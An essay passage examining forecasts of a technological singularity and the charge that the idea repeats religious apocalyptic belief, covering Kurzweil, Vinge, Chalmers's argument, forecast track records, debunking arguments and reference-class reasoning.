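Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says its tone was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, thinks the paper's larger point was that past data can't predict a system that adapts and regulates itself. The paper supports this reading, since it made the prediction conditional on population growing as it had before and called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would keep families to just over two children. But von Foerster and his co-authors expected such a mechanism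 to be extraordinarily difficult to set up, and mentioned legislation and heavy taxes. Some governments did use coercion, most notoriously China's, but birth rates also fell in countries where couples chose smaller families.

This was a proper forecast, with data, a mechanism, an error range and a result that could refute it. It was also wrong.

### Whether AI could restore the curve

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2019 that the same change had cancelled a technological singularity. Drawing on a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, he described a loop in which more people made more discoveries, discoveries produced more food, and food supported more people. By his reading of rough historical estimates, the world economy took less and less time to double for thousands of years, a trend that would have reached infinity in the early twenty-first century if it had continued.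 Around 1960 the doubling times stopped shrinking. Richer societies no longer had more children, so extra wealth no longer produced more inventors. Machines replaced much human labour, but they could not invent things themselves.

AI might restore the feedback loop if money can buy machines that do research. Discoveries would bring in money, which would buy more artificial researchers, which would make more discoveries. Alexander thought this could return the economy to hyperbolic growth until it hit some other bottleneck, even if the machines were not much cleverer than people. He called the argument very speculative and admitted that it depended on judging a lot of graphs by eye.

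His mechanism is plausible, but a closed loop produces hyperbolic growth only if the growth rate also rises as the economy gets bigger. If each doubling of technology takes more than twice as much research as the one before, even a rapidly growing population of AI researchers will fall behind. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 paper by Bloom and colleagues which found that research productivity was halving about every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to keep progress steady. Companies could add artificial researchers much faster than that, so the finding doesn't rule out Alexander's loop, though experiments and factories might still slow it.

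### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's dates

Good thought in 1965 that somebody would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. In his 1993 lecture, Vinge acknowledged a complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years. He named specific years so that "within thirty years" could not keep being pushed back, and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

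Vinge's window meets most of the requirements for a forecast. He based it on the steady improvement of computer hardware, gave a range of 25 years, and told his audience that he would accept a levelling-off of hardware performance as evidence against it. He repeated the dates in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), where he called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the fairly near future. The window has about four years left. Whether he was right may depend on the wording, since in 2010 he described creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect, and a machine could overtake people in mathematics long before it met that standard.

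Kurzweil expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029 and the singularity to come in 2045. In 2006 Kevin Kelly objected that exponential growth is smooth, so no point on the curve should be called a singularity. He added that on some of Kurzweil's charts the event would look near from any date. Kurzweil (2006) largely conceded the mathematics in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. He said the metaphor referred to the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are high but not infinite, and that "discussions of infinity are not relevant".

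Kurzweil drew a chart of the major steps in evolution and technology with logarithmic scales on both axes, and the journalist Kevin Drum extended its line into the future. Kurzweil called this extension invalid, and he was right. A logarithmic scale of years before the present has no zero, so it can't show the present or the future. For the same reason, the chart can't be used to predict a date, and shows at most that change has sped up.

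Smooth growth can still have sudden consequences. Kurzweil's example is the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it doubled from 10,000 connected computers to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it doubled from 10 million to 20 million, which looks the same on a logarithmic chart but mattered to far more people.

The date therefore depends on where Kurzweil puts the threshold. He estimates that simulating a human brain takes between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second. If computing power doubles every year, this hundredfold range shifts the date by less than seven years. An error in the doubling time would shift it much more. Forty doublings after 2005 lead to 2045 at one a year, but to 2085 at one every two years, and all these calculations cover only hardware.

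Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose research supplied much of the data in *The Singularity Is Near*, has been the most persistent critic of Kurzweil's curves. Modis thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the lower part of an S-curve for an exponential. Growth on an S-curve follows d*N*/d*t* = *aN*(1 − *N*/*M*), where *M* is the ceiling on *N*. When *N* is a hundredth of *M*, it grows at 99% of the exponential rate, so the two curves are hard to distinguish from early data. Kurzweil agrees that each technology levels off, but expects new ones to keep taking over.

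S-curves can mislead forecasters too. Fisher and Severini report that in 2005 Modis fitted one to internet use and expected use to level off at around 72%, but that it is now about 92% in the United States. Modis had warned that his figure was only notional.

Kurzweil's past record doesn't settle the argument, because he scored much of it himself. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports his assessment of 108 predictions from a 1999 book. He counted 89 as entirely correct by the end of 2009 and only one as "just wrong". The magazine found that scoring his predictions was difficult and contentious. His prediction for 2029 deserves more weight, because he made it well in advance and other people can judge it.

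### Whether forecasters aim for their own lifetimes

Kelly also suspected that people predict the singularity for when they would like it to happen. *The Maes-Garreau Point*, an essay on his blog The Technium, describes a 1993 talk by Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT. Maes had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted that humans would download their minds into computers. She compared each predicted date with the year that person would turn seventy, and according to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two matched in every case. Maes never wrote up the talk and didn't keep the data.

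Kelly turned this into a law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau: favourable predictions about future technology mostly fall just within the predictor's lifetime. He then collected predictions of the singularity. In half of them, the singularity fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming a lifespan of 100 years.

Half is not a majority, and the result depends heavily on the assumed lifespan. Kurzweil, born in 1948, will be 97 in 2045. Vinge, who died in 2024, would have turned 86 in 2030, the end of his window. Adams would have been 83 in 1921. If we assume that everyone lives to 100, all three men expected to see the event, even at the latest date they considered likely, but if we assume 80, none of them did.

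Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea on a larger collection. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had gathered 257 predictions about AI, going back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Sotala could compare the date with the predictor's expected lifespan in 65 cases, assuming that everyone would live to 80. The comparison did not support the claim that people predict AI just before their own deaths. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* later reported a correlation of −0.017, practically zero, between age and predicted waiting time in the same collection. If people chose dates near the end of their own lives, older predictors should have expected much shorter waits.

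This is good evidence against Kelly's general law, but weaker evidence against what Maes originally noticed. She had looked only at people who hoped to upload their minds, and they had more reason than most to want the technology within their lifetimes.

The most common prediction in the collection, from experts and others alike, was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, which did confirm another old joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. A date in that range is close enough to interest people, but nobody will hold the predictor to it for some time. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, but this finding came from a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they seem to have misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how a prediction was made as a record of who made it. Five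 people, including Kurzweil, Good and Moravec, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

Armstrong then compared the groups properly, though with very little data. Among researchers working on artificial general intelligence, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions from everyone else were more than 75 years ahead. People who choose to work on general AI probably expect it sooner than others do, so we can't tell from the figures which group was best informed.

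### Forecasts that were too slow

For decades, people who expected AI soon were usually disappointed. Recently, forecasters have tended to underestimate progress instead. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months typically took six to 18 months.

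Benjamin Todd, a writer who follows AI closely, has reported mistakes in his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more than most forecasters expected, but the score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an important open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

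One of his explanations applies to growth curves in general. He had treated a rise in a test score from 10% to 12% as equal to a rise from 2% to 4%, but when a score grows by doubling, the equivalent rise is from 10% to 20%. He had also expected progress to slow halfway back to its pace before 2024, and it didn't.

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and a different selection looks less dramatic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. On a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60%, and the result was later corrected to 72.6%. The large misses came mostly in 2026. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), one of its author's mid-January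 predictions, about the length of software tasks that AI could complete, already looked too cautious by early March.

Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he says they were right. He also predicted revenue of $225 billion a year for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, which may have been too optimistic. So far, AI has beaten expectations on tests and in mathematics, but the world economy has not returned to Alexander's curve. The test results make "AI always arrives later than predicted" a poor rule for the 2020s, but a high score on a mathematics test doesn't measure Good's loop.

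Predictions of catastrophe raise a different problem because they are hard to check against events. Shendruk, who compiled about 280 dated predictions of doomsday, observes that today's most prominent warnings usually come as probabilities instead. Hubinger, for example, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Humanity's survival to 2036 would not prove him wrong, since he never said that extinction was the likelier outcome, and if extinction did occur, nobody would be left to check his estimate.

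Shendruk goes too far in dismissing such numbers as bunk, because people can check a forecaster's probabilities on questions that will be settled sooner. Events that someone calls 10% likely should happen about one time in ten. A good record on mathematics scores or software tasks would give readers some reason to listen, but extinction is so unlike those questions that they would still need to examine the argument.

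### Whether the singularity is inevitable

Some proponents claim that the singularity will come whatever people do, which is a stronger claim than predicting a date. Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, use the term "transformationalists" for people who expect AI to change society profoundly, and distinguish those who think this change is inevitable from those who think it is only likely. They put Vinge, Kurzweil, Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in the first group. Bostrom belongs in the second, because he said that a posthuman future requires current trends to continue and superintelligence to be possible, and that neither is guaranteed.

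Kurzweil, Altman and Suleyman are all confident that technology will keep advancing, but for different reasons. Kurzweil sees exponential growth as the purpose of the universe and has called the singularity our destiny. Altman wrote in 2021 of an "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable" future. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman sometimes attributes the growth to demand, falling costs and companies' incentives, and sometimes treats it as a property of technology itself. Fisher and Severini object that the second explanation turns "technology" into an independent force with its own fate. The criticism is fair, because a technology advances only if researchers, investors and customers all act.

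They are less fair to Vinge, whose argument from competition is a prediction about how people will behave. A treaty that rival countries kept, for example, would be evidence against it.

Bostrom's caution doesn't satisfy Fisher and Severini either. In *Superintelligence* he relied on surveys of experts, but about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters, and the response rate was only 31%. Fisher and Severini therefore suspect that his figures repeat the singularity movement's assumptions in a more respectable form. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the later survey reached more than 1,000 researchers from leading conferences, and they expected progress in mathematics to come much later than it did.

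That result also counts against the paper's broader thesis, that disputes about AI's future are mainly philosophical and not open to scientific proof. Forecasts for the next two years can be tested, even if claims about the distant future may not be testable. In January 2025 Fisher and Severini gave several reasons why progress might slow, including falling research productivity and the danger that models trained on their own output would get worse. These worries were sensible, but AI has still advanced faster than most people expected.

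Their best point is that believing something is inevitable can help make it happen. A company that thinks somebody will certainly build superintelligence has a reason to build it first, and its rivals then have a reason to hurry. Coxon described similar thinking at Anthropic when he resigned. Moore's law worked similarly for decades. Chip manufacturers planned their research around the expected doubling because each assumed its competitors would keep up.

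The doomsday equation shows how a trend that looks inevitable can end. Von Foerster and his colleagues noted that technology had kept pace with population for over a hundred generations, and concluded "with considerable confidence" that it would do so for at least three more. Food supplies did keep up, but population growth began to slow within a decade. Many couples had their own reasons for wanting fewer children, so no treaty was necessary. By contrast, an AI company that slows down alone loses customers and investors to its competitors. Slowing AI would require far fewer people to change their minds than slowing population growth did, but each of them has more to lose by going first.

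## Whether an idea's origin counts against it

If historians proved that Kurzweil took his hopes from the Unitarian church of his childhood, that would not change how fast the price of computing has fallen. Critics who trace the singularity to religion usually think such a discovery would still count against the idea. They can reach that conclusion by a bad argument or a fairly good one, and people often confuse the two.

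### The genetic fallacy and debunking arguments

The genetic fallacy is the error of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. The Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane illustrates it in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) with the suggestion that Karl Marx had an agonising skin disease that reportedly causes self-loathing. Even if the disease explains why Marx wrote about alienation, it casts no doubt on what he wrote. To reject his claims, a reader has to find something wrong with his reasons.

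A debunking argument has a more modest conclusion. It is an argument that a belief is unsupported because its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether a bridge is safe has no business trusting the result, though the bridge may well be safe. Applied to the singularity, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People believe in the singularity because they have inherited a longing for a new world without death.
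2. That longing would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. Their belief is therefore unsupported.

This argument is not fallacious. If people would hold a belief no matter what the future was going to be like, the fact that they hold it is not evidence about the future.

Debunking a belief by its origin requires a very strong claim about causes, because every belief has some causes unrelated to its truth. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, and nobody thinks less of relativity for that. A critic has to show that the longing behind a belief kept evidence from affecting it. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, suggests that believers' expectations of AI come from an impulse of their own, and he may be right about many of them. But an impulse that draws someone to a subject doesn't undermine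 the person's conclusion if the conclusion was decided by evidence.

Kahane also distinguishes people who want to believe something and find good reasons for it from people who accept bad reasons because they want to believe. An outsider can partly tell them apart by how they treat unwelcome evidence. In 2000 Yudkowsky hoped everyone would live forever, but he now expects everyone to die, and a longing for paradise is unlikely to have led him to that conclusion. Critics have a better case against Kurzweil, who has kept the same dates for two decades, although someone whose evidence had held up would also have kept them.

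Nietzsche thought that the history of a belief could refute it. Kahane quotes his view that "historical refutation" is the definitive kind, and that belief in God falls away once people understand how it arose. Many people do lose a belief in this way, but a debunking argument shows only that they had no good reason to hold it, not that it was false.

### What debunking does to a probability

A small calculation makes the difference clear. Suppose someone thinks, on the evidence they have examined themselves, that there is a 10% chance of an intelligence explosion. They then learn that many clever people expect one. They judge that this would be four times likelier if an explosion really was coming than if it wasn't. The new probability is

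(0.1 × 4) / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.4 / 1.3 ≈ 31%.

Now suppose a critic persuades them that longing makes clever people equally likely to believe in the explosion whether or not it is coming. The 4 in the formula becomes a 1, and the probability returns to 10%. It falls no further, because the critic has removed one piece of evidence for the explosion without supplying any against it. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Kahane quotes, made the same point about attitudes that evolution gave us. If everyone shares such an attitude, that is no reason to think it justified, but it leaves open whether it is.

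The critic could push the figure below 10% only by showing that people are more likely to believe in the explosion if it isn't coming. A dealer's praise, for example, counts against a car if he praises only the cars that nobody else will buy. Jong and Visala discuss arguments of this type against belief in God in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*. In these arguments, the process behind the belief tracks falsehood or actively deceives people. No critic has shown that a longing for a new world is such a process.

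In practice longing seldom explains everything. Suppose an expert guided only by evidence would have an 80% chance of believing in an explosion if it was coming and a 20% chance if it wasn't. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that longing alone would make the expert believe in it, whatever the evidence. The expert's chance of believing is then 90% if the explosion is coming and 60% if it isn't. The ratio between these chances drops from 4 to 1.5, so the expert's belief raises a prior probability of 10% to only about 14%. A critic who proves that longing has some influence therefore weakens the testimony considerably but doesn't make it worthless.

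All of this concerns what people can learn from the fact that others believe something. The 10% figure came from other evidence, which a sceptic still has to examine.

### Chalmers's version of Good's argument

David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, gave the most careful statement of that evidence. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote Good's argument so that opponents could see exactly what they would have to deny. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His AI++ is at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He names three premises:

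- equivalence: there will be AI before long
- extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after
- amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after

Chalmers concludes that there will be superintelligence before too long. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. He qualifies every line of the argument with "absent defeaters", meaning unless something such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others. The argument therefore doesn't show that the singularity is inevitable.

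Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should manage it faster. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can copy. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build machines that use those processes. Other philosophers doubt that a machine could really think or be conscious, but Chalmers needs only machines that behave intelligently, since those would transform the world either way. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. By October 2026, according to Todd's review of forecasts, AI had solved hundreds of important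 open problems in mathematics, so the premise looks much better supported now than it did to Chalmers then.

Extension depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't extendible, because parents can't improve it to have more intelligent children. Perfectly simulating a brain isn't extendible either. Machine learning, which companies use to build AI today, is extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

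The amplification premise is the most doubtful. It requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how this could fail, a 10% gain in intelligence produces only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded forever, those gains add up to about 21%, enough for a clever machine but far less than the gap between a person and a mouse. *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues that the case for amplification rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has overcome this problem.

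Some critics deny that intelligence is a single, measurable thing. Chalmers shows that the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need that assumption. If better programmers can build systems that program better still, and programming ability correlates with another ability people care about, such as doing science, then an explosion in programming ability would bring an explosion in the other ability too. But he finds this more plausible for science than for happiness, and he expects some measures of intelligence to correlate poorly with wisdom. So even if every premise is true, the argument leads to extremely capable machines but leaves open whether anyone will be better off.

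None of these premises refers to a wish. A debunker can still cast some doubt on them, because Kahane notes that the origin of a belief matters most when people lack reasons and rely on intuition. For years, nearly everyone who discussed the proportionality thesis relied on intuition. Measurements are gradually replacing guesses as AI does more of the work of building AI.

### The record of failed predictions

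Another sceptical argument doesn't depend on why people believe in the singularity. Every earlier prediction of the end of the world, or of a new one, has turned out to be wrong, so this one probably is too. The LessWrong user taw (2010) put this most plainly in *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, grouping the singularity with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, which he said had a "consistent 0% success rate". Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, made a similar comparison with claims that a god will arrive soon. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor considers only fears about technology, which he says first took hold among the general public after the First World War. Since then people have expected the end to come from bombers, nuclear fallout, overpopulation, exhausted mines and global warming. He finds that they wait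 twenty or thirty years for each apocalypse, then lose interest without anyone having refuted it.

Forecasters call this taking the outside view. They predict how a case will turn out by looking at a reference class, a set of similar past cases, instead of working out how the case itself will unfold. This can work very well. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline. That answer was a better forecast than the one they made from their plans.

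Even taken at face value, a record of complete failure leaves the next prediction some chance of being right. Under a rule that goes back to the French mathematician Laplace, the chance of success after *n* failures and no successes is 1/(*n* + 2). If all of the roughly 280 doomsday predictions that Shendruk collected count as failures, the next has a chance of about one in 280. That chance is low, but evidence that is a hundred times more likely if the prediction is true than if it is false would raise it to 26%.

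Landau-Taylor's tally also makes the record look more uniform than it is. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly from the air. Landau-Taylor counts the prediction as a failure because civilisation survived, yet bombers burned whole cities and the war killed tens of millions of people. He also counts warnings about pollution as failures, though he explains that most rich countries required industry to clean up its waste and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. When people prevent a harm because they were warned of it, the warning looks false afterwards. In *The doomers were right*, algon33 questions whether the people who worried about past technologies were mistaken. The handloom weavers, at least, were right to fear that machines would ruin them.

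In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) notes that Yudkowsky and Soares cite dangers that people wrongly played down, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl. Shariatmadari offers counterexamples: Malthus, the Y2K bug and Yudkowsky's own earlier claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. But he concludes that someone can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial doom-monger and "still be right".

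A bigger problem is that the result depends on the choice of reference class. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the American economist Robin Hanson looks at past changes in how fast the world economy grew. He estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, and about every 900 years after some of them took up farming. Since the Industrial Revolution, world output has come to double about every 15 years. Growth became roughly 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry, and Hanson calls both changes singularities. He thinks another may be due, probably when machines can replace most human labour. If growth sped up by similar factors again, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to between about three weeks and three months. Hanson's article gives a range of a week to a month, which is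 faster than his own ratios imply.

Two transitions are very few to extrapolate from, and the two earlier ones Hanson adds, which start with the universe and with animal brains, are more speculative still. But two are enough to refute the idea that nothing on this scale ever happens. They give little support to people who predict such changes, since Hanson describes the transitions as seemingly unheralded, and no hunter is known to have forecast agriculture. Hanson's count of events is compatible with Taw's count of predictions, because the world may occasionally change beyond recognition even if the people who announce such changes are nearly always wrong.

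Briggs's readers proposed other classes. One replied to *The AI messiah* that the Aztecs, like many peoples outside Europe, suddenly faced invaders with far better technology and a fast-growing economy behind them. Briggs answered by narrowing his class to claims that a godlike creature is coming, perhaps soon, and will bring heaven on earth or destruction depending on what people do before it arrives. The narrower class fits Yudkowsky's early writings well but hardly fits Chalmers's three premises.

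Yudkowsky calls such exchanges "reference class tennis". If he had to choose a reference class, he would group self-improving AI with the origins of life and of human design, and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look foolish. He prefers to reason about causes. He writes "I am not the prophet Daniel", and denies that a similarity shows anything when there are so many differences. Hanson, whose argument he was also attacking, replied in the comments that concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" need a track record too. His reply is fair, because a causal argument built on vague concepts can go as wrong as a poor analogy.

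Roko, the LessWrong user behind the thought experiment about a vengeful superintelligence, suggested that reference classes work, when they do, because things that look alike often have similar hidden causes, and those causes determine what happens. The students' new essay had the same causes as their old ones. The singularity resembles the Second Coming in the scale of what it promises, but if it comes, computers and the people who program them will cause it. The failure of earlier prophecies is therefore good evidence about prophets but much weaker evidence about computers. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius correctly calculated that adding carbon dioxide to the air would warm the Earth, although nobody had made a successful prediction of that kind before.

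### Predictions that nobody could record

If someone had correctly predicted human extinction, nobody would be alive to record it. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a reply to Briggs on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that the long list of failed predictions gives little comfort, because people can only observe the failures. It draws on *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which argues that people systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that destroy observers occur.

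Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, shows that this goes too far. In a simple example, two kinds of planet are equally common at the start. Each century, the chance of a disaster that kills everyone is 10% on a dangerous planet and 0.1% on a safe one. After a hundred centuries, people survive on about one in 38,000 dangerous planets and about 90% of safe ones. All survivors necessarily have a past without a fatal disaster, but nearly all of them live on safe planets, so a long history is strong evidence that their planet is safe. Thomas accepts that survivors see fewer disasters than their planet's true risk would suggest, but he argues that the evidence from having survived so long cancels out this effect, so the historical record remains a reliable guide to the risk.

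He compares the mistake to a study of diet. If a researcher seeks out ten people aged a hundred who eat Mediterranean food, the fact that none has died of a heart attack shows nothing about the food. The result would be impressive if the researcher had picked ten people at random in their youth and all of them had reached a hundred.

So proponents can't dismiss humanity's survival as an illusion. It is good evidence that asteroids and volcanoes rarely wipe out a species like ours. It is much weaker evidence about the risk from superintelligent machines, because nobody could have built one for nearly all of our species' existence. The same point about causes weakens taw's argument, and it doesn't depend on a selection effect.

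The effect could in any case explain only why we see no successful predictions of extinction. If Christ had returned in 1260 or a perfect society had arrived in 1921, people would have been there to record it, so the record of failed promises of a new and better world isn't missing any successes. The argument therefore helps Kurzweil less than it helps Yudkowsky.

### Four replies from proponents

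Some proponents deny that the idea of the singularity has religious origins, some call those origins irrelevant, some accept them with pride, and others make the same charge against their critics.

Kurzweil denied the charge in 2008, saying that his idea came from research on technology trends. If he is right, the historians' version of the charge fails in his case. The debunking argument could still hold, because the longing behind a belief doesn't have to be inherited. Horgan attributed the idea to a wish to escape, which anybody might feel without Christian influence.

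In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank called the Sapience Project, Amnon Eden (2016) considers the comparison a distraction. He complains that people who dismiss the subject as cultish "Rapture of the Nerds" nonsense are attacking the legitimacy of the debate rather than its arguments. This is a correct objection to the genetic fallacy. But Eden also protests that one American think tank, by calling Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites", implicitly insulted some of the greatest names in computer science. Once a writer treats the eminence of worried people as a reason to worry, what made them worried becomes relevant. In the worked example, the debunking argument removed their testimony as evidence.

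Cannon and Steinhart treat the singularity's ancestry as a point of pride. Cannon doesn't find the comparison with religion insulting, and Steinhart lists the idea's predecessors to show how deep its roots go. A disreputable predecessor need not be an embarrassment. For centuries alchemists longed to make gold from other metals, with no good reason to think it possible. Nuclear physicists have since turned tiny amounts of bismuth into gold, at enormous expense, so the alchemists' belief was in a sense true. It would still have been foolish to invest in their workshops, and the singularity's long pedigree is likewise no reason to invest in it.

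The remaining reply is that scepticism about the singularity also has a history. The New Atlantis (2009) reported a talk in which Kurzweil listed things computers now did that critics had said they never would. He called the critics' reasoning an argument from incredulity. The reporter agreed that this kind of argument had often failed, but complained that Kurzweil addressed common misconceptions and not his ablest critics. Chalmers thinks the most important remaining way to deny that machines could match the brain is to hold that the mind is partly nonphysical and that nobody can reproduce its influence on behaviour. That view goes back to Descartes and is clearly related to Christian teaching about the soul. A reader of taw's post replied that all of taw's scepticism belonged to the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which the reader said had a success rate of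 zero.

It is unfair to mock sceptics for expecting next year to resemble this one. People who expect that are nearly always right, though they are badly wrong on the rare occasions when they err. Believers in the singularity have a more serious reply, which is that sceptics' beliefs can have discreditable causes too. This is sound as far as it goes, because, as Kahane says, such causes can lie behind beliefs on both sides of a dispute. But if longing explains the believers and pride in human uniqueness explains the doubters, the two explanations cancel out, and everyone returns to the probability they had reached from the other evidence, whether 10% or some other figure. Exposing either side's motives can't change that probability.

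### The pull of a familiar story

Critics can grant that the evidence matters and still argue that a familiar story makes people overrate it. This is a stronger objection, and none of these replies addresses it. Landau-Taylor argues something close to this in Palladium. He thinks the audience for tales of technological doom is so large that people accept arguments with gaping holes in them, above all a leap from "this is possible" to "this will happen soon". His example is a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra assumed what she acknowledged was a "relatively unrealistic path" because it was simpler to analyse.

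Small errors of this kind compound quickly. Suppose someone gives a prediction a 10% chance of being true, then meets two independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if it is true. Their estimate should rise to 31%. If a compelling story makes each piece seem five times as likely instead, they end up at 74%. They have reasoned from real evidence, so an opponent who accuses them of faith will seem to have missed the point.

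A claim's resemblance to religion can also bias people against it. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay that began as work for a religious studies class, concludes that climate scientists' warnings deserve more trust than AI researchers' because only the AI warnings resemble Christian prophecy. Its author admits to an extreme distrust of anything that looks like a religious narrative. Someone with that distrust may underrate strong evidence, just as an enthusiast overrates weak evidence. The climate warnings do deserve great trust, but the reason is that physics and temperature measurements support them.

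The rejoinder is most damaging to beliefs about things people badly want, have heard of all their lives and can't yet test. The return of the dead fits that description best, followed by immortality and a world in which superintelligent machines look after everyone. Eden distinguishes a singularity in which people become superintelligent from one in which machines do. Writers usually describe the first as a utopia, and it is far more vulnerable to the rejoinder. Chalmers's argument doesn't by itself support these hopes, since it argues only for capable machines.

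Predicted dates are open to suspicion for a different reason, because people who want to see the singularity could be tempted to predict it within their lifetimes. But the best test so far found no sign that forecasters do this, and recent forecasts of what AI can do have mostly underestimated the pace of progress.

The prediction of extinction falls somewhere in between. Hardly anyone longs for it, but people were telling stories about creatures that turn on their makers long before computers. Eden compares the film version of the singularity to the legend of the golem, a clay servant that runs out of control. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also depends on a series of judgements that nobody can check in advance, about what goals a superintelligence would have and whether it could get its way. A reader who finds the ending familiar has reason to re-examine those judgements carefully.

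The charge of repeating older utopian and apocalyptic beliefs is weakest against the claim that machines can come to design better machines. That claim contains no promise to anyone, and researchers can increasingly measure whether each generation of AI makes the next easier to build. The companies with the best data also have a strong interest in what people conclude from it, which is a more immediate worry than any ideas they may have inherited from apocalyptic religion.
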